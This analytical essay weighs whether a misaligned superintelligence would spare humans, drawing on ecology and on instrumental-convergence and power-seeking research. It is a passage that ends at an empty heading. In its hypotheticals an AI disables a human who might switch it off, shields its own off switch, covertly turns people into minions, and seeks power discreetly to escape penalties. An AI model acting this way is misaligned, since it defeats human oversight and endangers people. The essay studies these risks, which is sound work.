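# Would a more intelligent AI eliminate a species that does not compete with it?

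## The argument that an AI would leave a non-competing species alone

The non-competition argument is that a rational agent does not destroy a species that neither uses what the agent needs nor stands in its way. Many people apply it to artificial intelligence without naming it. They reason that humans need food, water and air while computers need electricity and metal, and that a machine much cleverer than its makers would surely have better things to do than exterminate them. A reader commenting on Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* described the difference as one of "diets" and concluded that carbon-based humans and machines made of silicon and metal should get along. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast host asks Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects human extinction, why an AI couldn't just blast off from Earth,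 go somewhere more interesting and leave people alone.

In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers and users intend. It need not be malicious, and the difference need not be large. Indifference means having no preference about whether humans survive. An instrumental goal is something wanted because it helps to achieve something else, as people want money for what it buys.

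The question is whether humans would survive if a misaligned superintelligence existed and could do as it wished. This is separate from how likely such an AI is, so someone who thinks one will never exist can still conclude that humans would not survive.

### The five premises

Proponents seldom write the argument out in full. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. AI and humans need different things, or there is enough for both.
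2. The AI's activities do not wreck the human habitat as a side effect.
3. Leaving humans alone costs the AI less than removing them.
4. Humans are no threat to the AI.
5. The AI has no other motive to kill humans.

"Rational" here means only that the agent chooses whatever best serves its goals, and if all five premises are true, killing humans serves none of them. The premises are fairly independent of each other. An AI could have all the energy it wanted and still worry that somebody might switch it off. It could bear no grudge against anyone and still make the planet uninhabitable while building something. So a good defence of one premise does little for the rest. (The failure of one premise would not prove that humans die, either. It would remove one of the grounds for thinking that they live.)

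### Evolution and the drive to dominate

The best-known defence concerns motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They think people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. In animals, the goal came from natural selection, which built survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. LeCun and Zador argue that because AI systems never went through natural selection, they have no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

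As evidence from nature, LeCun and Zador cite female Asian elephants, which live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone and whose females do not seek dominance. They suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The separation of intelligence from goals seems right, and the standard case for extinction relies on it too. But it implies that intelligence brings no wish to spare anyone, just as it brings no wish to rule. The animal examples concern rank within a species, not how one species treats another that lives on land it could use. LeCun and Zador also finish by assuring readers that even in the worst case the robots will stay under human command. That may be true, but it doesn't address the case in question, an AI that nobody commands.

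Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University, argues in his essay *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that the crucial fact about any superintelligent computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. Natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, because most organisms will destroy a rival if they can get away with it, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances such as kinship. Boudry thinks AI development is more like dog breeding. Breeders put down dogs that attack people, and developers, customers and regulators similarly weed out systems that harm users. Biologists count an animal as domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and humans still decide which AI models get built and released.

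Boudry was replying to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that AI is still subject to natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition among developers may weaken human safety measures, and that the AI designs that survive it will tend to be selfish. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which requires variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance, but not genes.

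Boudry and Simon Friederich answer in *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind the essay, that a process can meet those three conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. Engineers copy ideas across product lines, redesign whole systems at once, and can select for docility on purpose. Bacteria also often pick up genes from organisms that are not their parents, but the more a process depends on such borrowing, and above all on foresight, the less it resembles textbook natural selection. This reply is reasonable for AI as companies now develop it, but it helps less with the conditional question, because Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with each other, could be gravely dangerous. An AI that can do as it wishes is free to go feral, although selection would still require a population of such AIs.

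Boudry and Friederich also set aside the objection from instrumental convergence as outside their scope. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. If the thesis is correct, an AI could acquire these goals by reasoning about its task, without any evolutionary history.

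*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) addresses this objection. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces values to an organism's need to keep feeding and repairing itself or die, which makes some things good for it and others bad. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not maintain themselves. They produce outputs for other people and take their goals from a user's prompt, so in Heylighen's view they have no intrinsic drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. He also argues that instrumental convergence presupposes an agent with a utility function, a formal measure of how good each outcome is, and that no physical computer could calculate one for the real world because too many variables interact.

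That last step looks weak. Companies and animals can't compute a complete utility function either, yet they gather resources. The claim about language models is more plausible, at least for a chatbot answering one question at a time. But if it holds for every future AI, then no AI will have goals of its own to pursue against human wishes. That would be a reason to think the feared AI won't exist, but not evidence of how it would behave if it did.

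### The claim that machines prefer space

Other writers defend the premise that needs do not conflict by pointing to the resources of space. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract that Live Science published from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that humans and machines live in different realms. Humans thrive in a thin, wet film at the surface of the Earth, while machines do best in a cold vacuum and work poorly around water. He argues that an AI would have no reason to compete with people for their planet, because space is in effect boundless and human demands are small beside the energy available to any advanced technological civilisation. Stock doesn't think that humans could defend themselves if he were wrong. He calls the ways in which an AI could eliminate humanity trivial and numerous,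 and his confidence rests entirely on the AI having no reason to use them.

The physicist Frank Tipler had made a similar argument a decade earlier. *AI's Will Save Us All* (Tipler, 2015) argues that humans can live only in a narrow shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. Tipler expects them to leave for good, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. The comparison is an odd one, since many people live in the Rift Valley today, and a species can expand without abandoning the place it started from. Tipler also mentions in passing that the AIs may colonise the Moon and Mars or "perhaps, take the planets apart". The only reason he gives for why they would not do the same to the Earth is that they will not want to come back.

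Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks was used in smartphone speech recognition, argues that the people to fear are those who share your goals, because you may have to fight them for what you both want. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he says this is why man's worst enemy is another man. He expects AIs to be curious about humans at first, but later to be interested mainly in other AIs, as frogs are in other frogs. He also expects them to go where the resources are, and by his figure there is a billion times more sunlight in space than on Earth. He told the consulting firm BCG that being smarter than ants does not make people want to kill them.

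Schmidhuber's rule about shared goals is really about shared needs, since two parties with entirely different goals can still need the same land or power. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that evolution gave humans no special feeling for what lies a hundred meters underground, yet humans dig enormous pit mines because metal is useful for things they do care about. An AI that cared only about computation would still have uses for matter and energy, such as building and cooling more processors.

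None of this refutes the argument from space. If the resources elsewhere are vast enough, an AI might lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. Whether it would do so then depends on how small the loss is and whether the AI has any reason to accept even a small one.

### Hostility and indifference

LeCun, Zador, Boudry and Schmidhuber argue mainly against the idea that machines would turn on humans out of aggression or a lust for power. Two of them name *The Terminator* in their title. Their arguments against this idea are fairly good, but the usual case for extinction assumes that the AI is indifferent to humans. In a line people still quote from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

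In a March 1999 email exchange, preserved in Billy Brown's *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Brown wrote that he couldn't see a superintelligence worrying about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why not. He argued that if the AI were better off with the atoms, "however slightly", everyone could end up dead unless its makers had ensured that it was ethical. Brown replied that an AI would invent its own ethics long before it became superintelligent.

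The argument depends on Bostrom's phrase "however slightly". An indifferent AI has no reason to kill humans for the sake of killing them and no reason to spare them for their own sake, so a tiny practical advantage is enough to decide what it does. Showing that an AI would lack hatred, ambition and a survival instinct therefore leaves most of the question open, because the answer also depends on side effects, the burden of coexistence and the threat from humans.

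The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this objection to LeCun and Zador in a public comment thread. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, and The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) covered it. Russell described a toy model, with no emotion in it, in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and pressing the button carries no penalty, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best policy is therefore to press it, however small *p* is.

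Zador objected that the toy model is unrealistic. He argued that a robot that attacked humans would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have many other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This criticism of the model is fair, since adding either retaliation or other options can change the best policy. LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, which is again a claim about whether a misaligned AI will exist. Russell answered Zador that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

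### Four outcomes that people run together

In the force-field case no one has died, and yet something has gone badly wrong. The debate has four different outcomes in play, and people often slide from one to another:

- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control cannot easily be regained.
- An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes.
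- Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to determine their own future, whether or not they survive.
- Extinction is the death of every human. A disaster that killed billions and left some survivors would not count.

A single AI system could escape control without taking over anything. A takeover disempowers humans by definition, but humans could also lose power by willingly handing over decisions a few at a time. The non-competition argument, if sound, rules out extinction but not escape from control, takeover or disempowerment.

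Stock gives an example, half in jest, while arguing that an AI would want to keep people around. He imagines an AI of middling intelligence that makes humans its minions while letting them believe the machines are serving them. It gets them to build power plants, manufacture chips, mine rare earths, install monitors everywhere and give it control of their weapons. Everybody in this story is alive, and many are enthusiastic about the project, but they have lost any say in where it leads and could do nothing if the AI changed its plans.

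In a comment under the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, one critic judged that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%. The critic also complained that the essay explained poorly why the figure should be 50% and not 1%, and asked for a quantitative comparison, beginning with how many more resources an AI could get by killing people.

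## What has happened to species that do not compete with humans

Biologists have studied for about a century what happens to a species that lives alongside a stronger one. Their work is mainly relevant to two premises of the non-competition argument: that AI and humans need different things, and that the AI's side effects would be harmless.

The non-competition argument usually starts from competitive exclusion, the principle that two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause proposed the principle in 1932 after experiments with cultures of yeast and *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. The argument is that if sharing a need dooms the weaker species, a species with separate needs should be safe. How separate the needs must be depends on the numbers involved, and ecologists have a simple model for working this out.

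### The Lotka–Volterra model

The competitive Lotka–Volterra equations describe two populations that draw on a common resource:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which they change over time *t*. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ are how fast each species multiplies, per head, when it has plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest population of each species that the habitat can support when the other is absent. The coefficient α₁₂ is the share of one species 1 member's needs that one member of species 2 uses up, and α₂₁ is the same with the species swapped.

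Species 1 stops growing when N₁ + α₁₂N₂ reaches K₁, because its own members and its competitors have used everything it could live on. Both species survive in the long run if K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and K₂ > α₂₁K₁. These conditions mean that a few members of either species can still multiply when the other has filled the habitat. The growth rates don't appear in these conditions. They affect how quickly the populations settle, but not which species survive.

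Suppose the habitat can hold 100 of species 1 or 1,000 of species 2, and that species 1 has almost no effect on species 2. If each member of species 2 uses 0.2 of what a member of species 1 needs, then 1,000 of them use as much as 200 members of species 1 would. The habitat can support only 100, so species 1 dies out. If each uses 0.05 instead, they use as much as 50 would, and species 1 survives at about half its original numbers. Species 1 survives only if each member of species 2 uses less than 0.1.

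So a slight overlap with a very abundant competitor can be enough to eliminate a species. The outcome can also change while the overlap stays the same. With an overlap of 0.05, species 1 still dies out if the carrying capacity of species 2 later rises to 2,000, though an observer who visited before then would have reported that the two species coexisted.

If the overlap is zero, species 2 takes nothing that species 1 needs, and species 1 is safe as long as its carrying capacity stays at 100. But suppose each member of species 2 lowers that capacity by 0.1, perhaps by draining a bit of the wetland where species 1 breeds. Once species 2 has 1,000 members, the wetland can no longer support any members of species 1. The arithmetic is the same as for competition, because in both cases the final size of population 1 is its original carrying capacity minus a constant times N₂.

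This model is crude because it assumes that every effect is proportional to population numbers and that individuals mix evenly, whereas real species often escape exclusion by feeding in different places or at different times. We need the historical record to learn how often extinction happens without competition, since the model can only show that it is possible.

### What drives species extinct

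Ecologists who look for extinctions caused by competition find surprisingly few. In *Biotic Globalization*, Davis (2003) found that predators and diseases introduced to new parts of the world had wiped out many native species, especially on islands and in lakes, but that very few extinctions seemed to be caused by introduced species that only competed with the natives. Davis suggested that competition may be less deadly than predation, or may take longer to drive a species extinct.

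Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, found a similar pattern among island plants. Oceanic islands have almost exactly as many established foreign plant species as native ones, but competition from the foreign plants has driven few native plants extinct. Animals fared worse, and introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions that Sax and Gaines linked to invasive species. "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," Sax told The New York Times in 2008. To eliminate a species, a competitor would have to be better than it at everything, in every part of its habitat.

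Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, examined the 2003 Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's catalogue of threatened and extinct species. Habitat loss was a cause of decline or a potential threat for 6,069 of the 18,318 species (33%). Hunting, fishing and other exploitation affected 7.6%, and introduced species only 6%. Competition from introduced species threatened 137 species, while predation and grazing by them threatened 161. Farm livestock, counted separately, affected 521 plant species and 92 animal species. Gurevitch and Padilla thought Davis was only partly right, because competition threatened more plants than animals, predation threatened more animals than plants, and neither was clearly the greater danger overall.

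Their figures for extinct species are less reliable. They reported that introduced species were a listed cause for fewer than 2% of 762 recent extinctions. Clavero and García-Berthou replied in January 2005, in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, that the database had threat codes for only 39 of those species. Any known causes for the rest were in other fields. One entry described the robust white-eye, a Lord Howe Island bird that was common before 1918 and collapsed after black rats arrived. Clavero and García-Berthou read each entry and found causes for 170 of the 680 extinct animals. Invasive species were a cause of 91 of these extinctions, habitat destruction of 82 and harvesting of 77. Many species had more than one cause.

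Ricciardi (2004) objected that any count of global extinctions misses much of the damage, because a species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them without going extinct. Similarly, an AI could do people a lot of harm without driving them extinct.

At first sight, the rarity of extinction by competition seems to help the non-competition argument. I think it does the opposite.

 

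If competition seldom causes extinction, then a species without competitors still faces the major causes of extinction. Habitat loss can fairly be called competition, because farmers and forest birds both need the land. But on this definition hardly any species counts as non-competing, since every species has to live somewhere. Comparing only the birds' diet with ours would miss this conflict, because forest birds don't eat soybeans.

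### The sea mink

Some species have died out without even competing with humans for land. The sea mink lived on the coast of New England, around the Gulf of Maine, and was extinct by the end of the nineteenth century. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses it to illustrate the danger of indifference. Hunters killed off the sea mink, but nobody "sought to exterminate" it. Eden makes the same point about pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they dislike pigs.

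The sea mink did not threaten people or hold back their economy, so it met most of the conditions that are supposed to keep a species safe. Hunters wiped it out anyway because its fur was worth more to them than the living animal. Each hunter had little reason to leave animals for the others to catch, whereas a single owner who wanted a steady supply of fur would have kept a breeding stock. The case shows that extinction does not require hostility, but it is weaker evidence of what a single far-sighted AI would do.

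### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Some people take a more hopeful view of nature because many species live alongside stronger ones without disaster. They sort these relations into three kinds. In mutualism, both sides gain. Humans could probably eradicate bees, for example, but protect them because they pollinate crops. In avoidance, each side does better by keeping away than by fighting, as with swimmers and jellyfish. Indifference is the most common relation, and the standard example is plankton, which most people never think about.

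The proponents imagine bee intellectuals in 10,000 BC worrying about the growing powers of *Homo sapiens*. The bees would have some reason to worry, but they would overrate the danger because they had not understood how useful pollination would be to humans. Jellyfish and plankton with similar fears would also have been mostly wrong. On this view, catastrophe makes up a small part of relations between species, and people should expect the same of relations between humans and AI.

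One objection is that a superintelligence would be far more capable than any animal. The proponents answer that greater capability makes both elimination and avoidance easier, so it gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Divers with a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, for example, might use it only on the few that got in their way. They add that attempts at destruction tend to get harder as they go on, because the victims adapt and fight back.

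A stronger agent has more ways to kill another species and more ways to stay out of its way, and its strength alone doesn't determine which it will choose. But this applies only to deliberate choices about the other species. Much of the damage in the extinction record is a by-product of activities such as farming and logging, which greater capability allows on a larger scale. People with stone axes could not have cleared a forest the size of a country. An AI could use its extra ability to limit its side effects, but it would need a reason to do so.

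The examples also live in places that humans have had little wish or ability to rebuild. Jellyfish and most plankton live in the sea. Gurevitch and Padilla found that the modern extinctions on the Red List included 570 species from land, 222 from fresh water and only 21 from the sea. They attribute the low marine risk to the size and openness of the oceans, which let survivors recolonise empty areas. Humans live on land, so they would have no comparable refuge from an AI that set out to build there.

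Bees are a better case, but their protection depends on pollination being hard to replace. Horses were also useful, but their numbers fell when engines replaced them.

The proponents concede that human indifference has left many rainforest plants and animals considerably worse off. They also say that the effect of an indifferent AI would depend entirely on its goals. An AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilisation, whereas people might never notice one that wanted to master the board game Go. Whether mastering Go would have so little effect is a question about instrumental goals. Since indifference covers both the plankton and the rainforest, we can infer very little from an AI's indifference about whether humans would survive it.

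### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are stronger than people and pose no danger to civilisation, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do. Human Progress reports that Stuart Russell calls the possibility of humans ending up in the same position the "gorilla problem". Nick Bostrom drew the same comparison in his book *Superintelligence*. He argues that humans are dominant because they have cleverer brains than other animals, so even cleverer machines could become very powerful, and humanity's fate would then depend on what the machines did.

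This argument is about power, and it illustrates disempowerment better than extinction because gorillas still exist. It is relevant here because gorillas cannot guarantee their own survival. Their survival depends on whether people want the land gorillas live on, and on whether enough other people want gorillas to go on existing.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds this kind of argument suggestive but far from airtight. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. This is a good reason to doubt that every superhuman AI would dominate humans, but it doesn't apply to an AI that can already do as it wishes.

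### Reference-class estimates

It is easy to pick single examples that suit a conclusion, so Freitas-Groff tries to use frequencies instead. He looks at reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to a new one that their frequency can serve as a first estimate. For the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), the classes he considers include asteroid impacts, product recalls and earlier inventions. He gives the most weight to cases where a species emerged that was much more capable than those around it, and asks what share of the other species then died out.

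The answer depends on which species count as "much more capable". If only humans do, the shares are high. But other great apes and primates are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has caused an extinction. So he also divides the human figures by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species.

| Share of species lost | Humans only | Divided by 8 great apes | Divided by 450 primates |
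|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna (very large animals), soon after humans arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, soon after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He also includes invasive mammals because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem. Each introduced predator raises an island bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points, but introduced herbivores do not raise it.

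The weighted average of this class for extinction within fifty years is 6.7% in the document's summary and 8.2% in its detailed section. The geometric mean, which very small values pull down much further, is below 1% in both places. Combining all his classes, Freitas-Groff puts the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of current human resources, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He describes the exercise as rough and warns against treating it as definitive.

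The result depends mostly on the division by 8 or 450. Dividing makes sense for someone who asks what happens when a fairly clever new species appears, without knowing whether it will dominate the rest. An AI that can do as it wishes is already assumed to be dominant, so humans are the closest comparison and the undivided figures are the relevant ones. The combined estimates also cover AGI in general, including AGI that does what its makers want, so the figure for a misaligned AI that can do as it wishes should be higher.

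The 50% figure has limits as evidence, though. It is based on only one species, humans, and changes in climate may have contributed to the extinctions that followed their arrival. Large animals also tend to breed slowly and live in small numbers, while there are more than eight billion humans spread over every continent. But humans are large land animals that occupy a lot of territory, so they are more like megafauna than plankton.

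### Differences between animals and AI

Freitas-Groff has no firm view on whether the figures for species are too high or too low for AI. They could be too low because the absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as the gap in intelligence, or too high because humans may get to design the AGI. Mammoths had no influence on what early humans wanted, but developers choose how to train an AI, can test it, and can decline to release it. This difference is probably the biggest weakness of every animal comparison. It matters less for a misaligned AI, because by definition its developers failed to give it the goals they intended, though a partial failure might still leave it with some concern for people.

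The causes of death would differ too. Disease, predation and over-harvesting explain many animal extinctions, but an AI has no use for meat or fur. Freitas-Groff replies that in all of these cases a species expanded into an ecosystem and used it without regard for its neighbours. That description fits habitat destruction well but fits hunting less well, because hunters wanted the animals themselves.

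The familiar examples are also a biased sample. People think of bees, jellyfish and gorillas partly because these animals are still here, while few people have heard of the extinct sea mink. Some surviving species also depend on human goodwill, such as nature reserves and hunting bans, which an indifferent AI would not have.

Humans and other animals also share many basic needs. A civilisation that removed the oxygen from the air, or heated the planet until crops failed everywhere, would kill its own members along with the gorillas. Self-interest therefore limits how far people change the habitats of other species. A machine that needs neither oxygen nor crops would not face that limit, so in this respect its different needs make it more dangerous to humans.

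## Why an AI with unrelated goals might still seek resources

An AI that wanted only to master Go would probably play better with more computers and electricity. Two papers argue that more resources would help an AI achieve most goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", including drives to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

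In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) split the idea into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

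The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He dislikes calling these "drives" because the word suggests a craving. His example is filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do but nobody would call a drive.

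### The inference step by step

The argument that leads from these theses to danger for humans has four steps:

1. The AI has a final goal, which could be almost anything.
2. Energy, matter and computing power would help it achieve that goal, as they would help with most goals.
3. The AI therefore tries to get more of them.
4. It goes far enough to take what humans live on.

The argument does not require knowing the AI's goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares this to chess, where a player weaker than the computer Deep Blue could predict that it would win without being able to predict its exact moves.

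Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might want more than enough computers to run its own mind, even if it had no social rivals and so lacked the concern for status that largely drives people to accumulate wealth. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, backup systems or defences, whatever its goal. It could also build probes that copy themselves, so launching one would eventually bring in the resources of many star systems. Since this would take so little effort, even resources of slight value would be worth having. An AI that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to guard that region and work out how best to run it.

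He also gives exceptions. An AI without such technology, or one surrounded by equally powerful rivals, might lose more than it gains by acquiring resources. Neither exception is very reassuring if the AI can do as it wishes.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom saw the two theses as the outline of an argument that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. (An existential catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects, whether or not it kills everyone.) Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged this claim and never set the argument out carefully. Most of the later debate is about whether anyone can set it out carefully.

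### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Turner defines power, both there and in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

A simple example shows how the proof works. Suppose an AI can take one of two actions. The first leads to a single end state, A, where it stays for good. The second leads to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. The AI cares only about where it ends up. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a reward for each end state independently from the same distribution, and ignore ties.

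Going to the junction is better than going to A whenever the highest of the four rewards is at B, C or D. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the junction is better three times in four. If the junction led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be better 99 times in 100. If A stands for being switched off, most randomly chosen goals give the AI a reason to avoid A, even though none of them includes survival.

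Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state *s* like this:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and V*(*s*) is the total reward from now on if the AI acts optimally. E is the average over all the reward functions the AI might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts after one step of delay. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

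The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains that it works by shuffling rewards among states. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and A receives the 4 in only six. Turner and colleagues prove the general version for two actions that lead to separate regions. If one region contains a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, at least as many shuffles favour the larger region as the smaller one.

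The proof assumes that the AI always finds the best policy for its reward function, that the world has a finite number of states, and that rewards attach to states and add up over time. It gives equal weight to every way of rearranging the rewards among the states, as if the resulting goals were all equally likely. It does not model how the AI is trained. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

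### From useful to worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the usefulness of resources to an AI doesn't show that it would pursue them. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. One might reply that getting rich would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about its desires.

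He then tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking what she would choose if she were rational. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one example, her chances of choosing the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

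When one choice leads to another, Gallow finds that Sia also leans towards keeping her desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The toy case shows the same effect, since the junction offers a further choice. But he denies that having more choices is the same as having more resources, and he finds no bias towards resources, technology, survival or cognitive enhancement. If Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

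Random desires are an odd model of an AI that a company has trained, though. Sia is as likely to want fewer paperclips as more, and she may care which button she presses for its own sake. People mostly try to give AI systems goals that involve getting something done in the world, and energy and computing power help with a large share of those goals. So Gallow's method may well understate how often a real AI would want resources. But this reply relies on knowing something about the AI's goals, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

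Nate Sharadin objects to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that the same means would help with most goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argues that this claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusion. This is a fair demand on a general thesis about all possible goals, but it matters less for particular goals, since a power station plainly helps an AI that wants to run more computers.

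### Wanting money and robbing banks

David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputes the last step. He grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone making the case for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that they would find power useful, or even pursue some of it, is not enough.

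Calling the AI misaligned doesn't close this gap, because an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. Thorstad says the argument needs a much worse misalignment, such as an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or one that values something else enough to outweigh this harm. He doubts that training will produce either. Known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as one trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect the keys. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

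That answer is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. It shows only that the model can identify what people would object to, and as Thorstad says, a system that wanted to disempower humans would be unlikely to announce it. His doubts about training mainly concern whether a severely misaligned AI will ever exist. His point about degree would still matter if one did, because the green-tea AI would presumably let people live.

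He also makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that it supports a different claim from the one at issue, because an AI can avoid being switched off without trying to take over the world.

Another objection uses a trick that Thorstad calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The AI can never leave the network, and in each state it does something like counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the toy case, if ten sheep-counting states replace A, the first action becomes the better one ten times in thirteen. If a real AI would choose Dreamland for this reason, the danger is easy to remove. If it would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

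Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One shuffle swaps the two numbers, but it isn't mere luck that he has the values he does. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

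The Dreamland objection is the most damaging, because it shows that the three-in-four figure depends on treating the end states as separate prizes. But the informal argument that an AI would seek resources doesn't depend on counting states. Energy is useful because it makes many projects more likely to succeed, however we label the results. The shuffling objection is right that training matters, but training could make an AI either more or less likely to seek resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that seeking power often produces useful results, which earn rewards. Developers who punish power-seeking when they see it could end up rewarding AI systems that seek power discreetly.

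### How much of the claim survives

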